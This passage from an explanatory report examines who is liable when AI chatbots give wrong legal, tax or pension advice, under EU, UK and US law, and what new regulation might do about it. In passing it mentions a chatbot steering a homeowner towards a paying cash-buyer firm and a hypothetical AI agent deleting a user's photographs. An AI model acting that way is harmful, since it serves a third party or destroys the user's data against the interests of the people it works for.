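A claimant in a product liability case has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused a kind of damage the law recognises, but normally doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Financial loss alone usually doesn't qualify as such damage. American courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law, and the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers only death, injury and damage to property.

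The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software and AI systems. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of personal data files. Its preamble states that pure economic loss should not by itself create liability. A saver who paid too much tax because of a chatbot's wrong advice would therefore have no claim under the directive for the overpayment. If an AI agent deleted the saver's family photographs, the cost of recovering them could be covered.

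Even if the software counts as a product, that might not settle a dispute about its advice. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled on the case of a reader who suffered a skin reaction after following a newspaper health column, which mistakenly advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes information as such. A claimant could argue that an AI model generates its advice, while a newspaper only carries it, but courts have yet to decide this.

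The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on it.

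The withdrawn proposal could have covered financial loss where national law did, but it would have given the saver limited help. A chatbot that answers questions about pensions is not usually a high-risk system under EU law, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. The court could have presumed that the company's fault led to the wrong answer only if it considered this excessively difficult to prove. The saver would still have had to prove the fault and show that the wrong answer caused the loss. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, wanted the company to bear the burden of proof instead. Under that rule, companies would find it hard to prove that they had taken enough care over any one sentence from a model, and some might stop answering questions about money.

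### Consumer law and contract terms

A consumer who pays for a chatbot has a contract with the provider. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, paid digital content must be of satisfactory quality and match its description, and a trader must provide a service with reasonable care and skill. The trader's terms can't remove these rights. A subscriber given the wrong pension limit could claim that the chatbot failed one of these standards.

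The provider would probably argue that it never promised a chatbot without errors. If it describes its product as a general assistant that can make mistakes, one mistake does not prove that the product differs from its description. A subscriber would have a better case if the provider had advertised accurate tax answers, or if the chatbot had made the same mistake for months.

People with free accounts have less legal protection, because the Act's rules on digital content generally apply only when the consumer has paid. Free models also failed more often than paid ones in Saturn's test. People who can least afford an adviser may therefore get more wrong answers and have fewer rights when they lose money.

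Consumer law also bans misleading advertising and sales practices. A claimant must usually prove that a company made a misleading claim and that the claim caused a loss. In the UK, individuals have a right to damages mainly when the practice led them to buy from or pay the trader. This right could cover a £200 subscription bought because of a false claim about accuracy, but it is unlikely to cover a £6,560 loss on a pension with another company. Many US states let consumers sue more broadly over deceptive practices, though a user who saw no specific promise would struggle to identify what had deceived them.

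Contract terms can limit how much a user recovers, even when a claim succeeds. OpenAI's terms for US users, for example, have capped its liability at the user's payments over the previous year or $100, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month and loses $8,000 could recover at most $240, or 3% of the loss. Users may also have to go to arbitration and give up the right to join a class action. A court can refuse to enforce terms that it finds grossly unfair, but challenging the cap could cost more than the loss. UK consumers have better protection, since an unfair term does not bind them and a company cannot cap its liability for a careless service below the price paid.

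### The order against DoNotPay

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, can act even if no user has proved a loss. In its best-known case about AI legal advice, it alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed attorneys to check the quality of its legal features (Federal Trade Commission, 2025).

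The Federal Trade Commission's final *Decision and Order*, from January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order bars it from claiming that its service works like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence. Qualified people must have carried out the tests behind that evidence objectively, using methods the profession generally accepts. The order also covers other professional services, including accounting, and lasts for at least twenty years.

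The FTC objected to DoNotPay's advertising and did not have to show that any particular customer had received a wrong answer. DoNotPay may still offer legal help if it doesn't exaggerate what the service can do. This makes the order a useful precedent against companies that sell a specialised tool as a replacement for a lawyer. A company that calls its chatbot a general assistant and warns of mistakes could give the same wrong advice without making the claim the FTC objected to.

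Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, has published a proposal to replace licensing with rules based on harm. The proposal combines safe harbours, which protect companies that meet set conditions, with disclosure and liability for fraud, negligence and false advertising. The DoNotPay case suggests that the rule against false advertising could work. Liability for negligence is a less reliable safeguard, because a user would have to prove that the company owed them a duty and broke it.

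### New duties for providers

Legislators could create a duty of care that does not depend on the courts' existing tests. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) proposes a duty on AI companies to reduce "careless speech", meaning plausible and confident output that is inaccurate or misleading, or that leaves out important context. Many of the errors in the answer tests, including omissions, fit this description. But a court would still need to decide how much care is enough when no model is free of errors. A vague standard could also lead companies to refuse difficult questions.

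A duty of loyalty would require a company to put the user's interests ahead of its own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has long argued that online companies that hold people's data should owe such duties, as doctors and lawyers do. For chatbots, this duty could stop a company from steering a homeowner towards a paying advertiser, as Copilot did with its link to a firm that buys houses for cash. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, object that directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose profits may depend on exploiting users. Even a loyal company's chatbot can get a pension limit wrong, and most of the errors in the tests had no obvious commercial motive.

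Compulsory accuracy testing would address errors more directly. In one version, a regulator or independent body would exempt AI legal tools from the ban on unlicensed practice if they passed a public test. The regulator would have to decide what counts as a pass. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, could pass or fail on its Legal Research Bench results, depending on whether the regulator counted the marks it earned or only its fully acceptable answers.

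Testing would also be expensive if it aimed to catch rare errors. If a chatbot answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, the tester can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. Repeating this for ten areas of law in fifty states would take 150,000 answers. Experts would need 25,000 hours to mark them at ten minutes each. The results would apply only to that version of the model. Testing a few high-risk topics, such as appeal deadlines, would be more realistic. Companies might then train their models on those topics and neglect others, though better answers on the tested topics would still be useful.

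Incident-reporting rules would require companies to tell a regulator about serious mistakes. The amended S7263 includes a small version of this, a state website for complaints about chatbots that impersonate professionals. A regulator could learn from these reports that thousands of people had received the same wrong deadline, while there was still time to warn them. But the company sees the conversation, not what the user does next, and users often don't notice the error. Companies that investigate complaints carefully could also appear more dangerous than those that ignore them. Regulators could reduce both problems by counting confirmed wrong answers on specified topics, whether or not anyone had reported a loss.

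Insurance or a compensation fund could pay people without a long court case, but the price is hard to set. If one question in 10,000 leads to a loss, and the average loss is £400, cover costs 4p per question before expenses. If one in 100 does, it costs £4, which few users of a free chatbot would pay. Nobody has measured the real rate well enough to choose between these figures. One faulty update could also produce thousands of similar claims at once, whereas insurers prefer losses that occur independently. Deciding whether the chatbot's answer caused each loss could cost more than many of the claims are worth.

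A regulatory sandbox lets companies offer, under supervision, a service that would otherwise break the rules. Utah's Supreme Court created one for legal services in 2020. Participants may give legal advice through software but must report data on their services, including evidence of harm to consumers. This data is a better guide to real use than a chatbot's answers to set questions. But people who never discover that the advice was wrong won't complain, so a sandbox should also have lawyers check a random sample of answers. Companies that run general-purpose chatbots have little reason to join, since their products already answer legal questions everywhere without permission.
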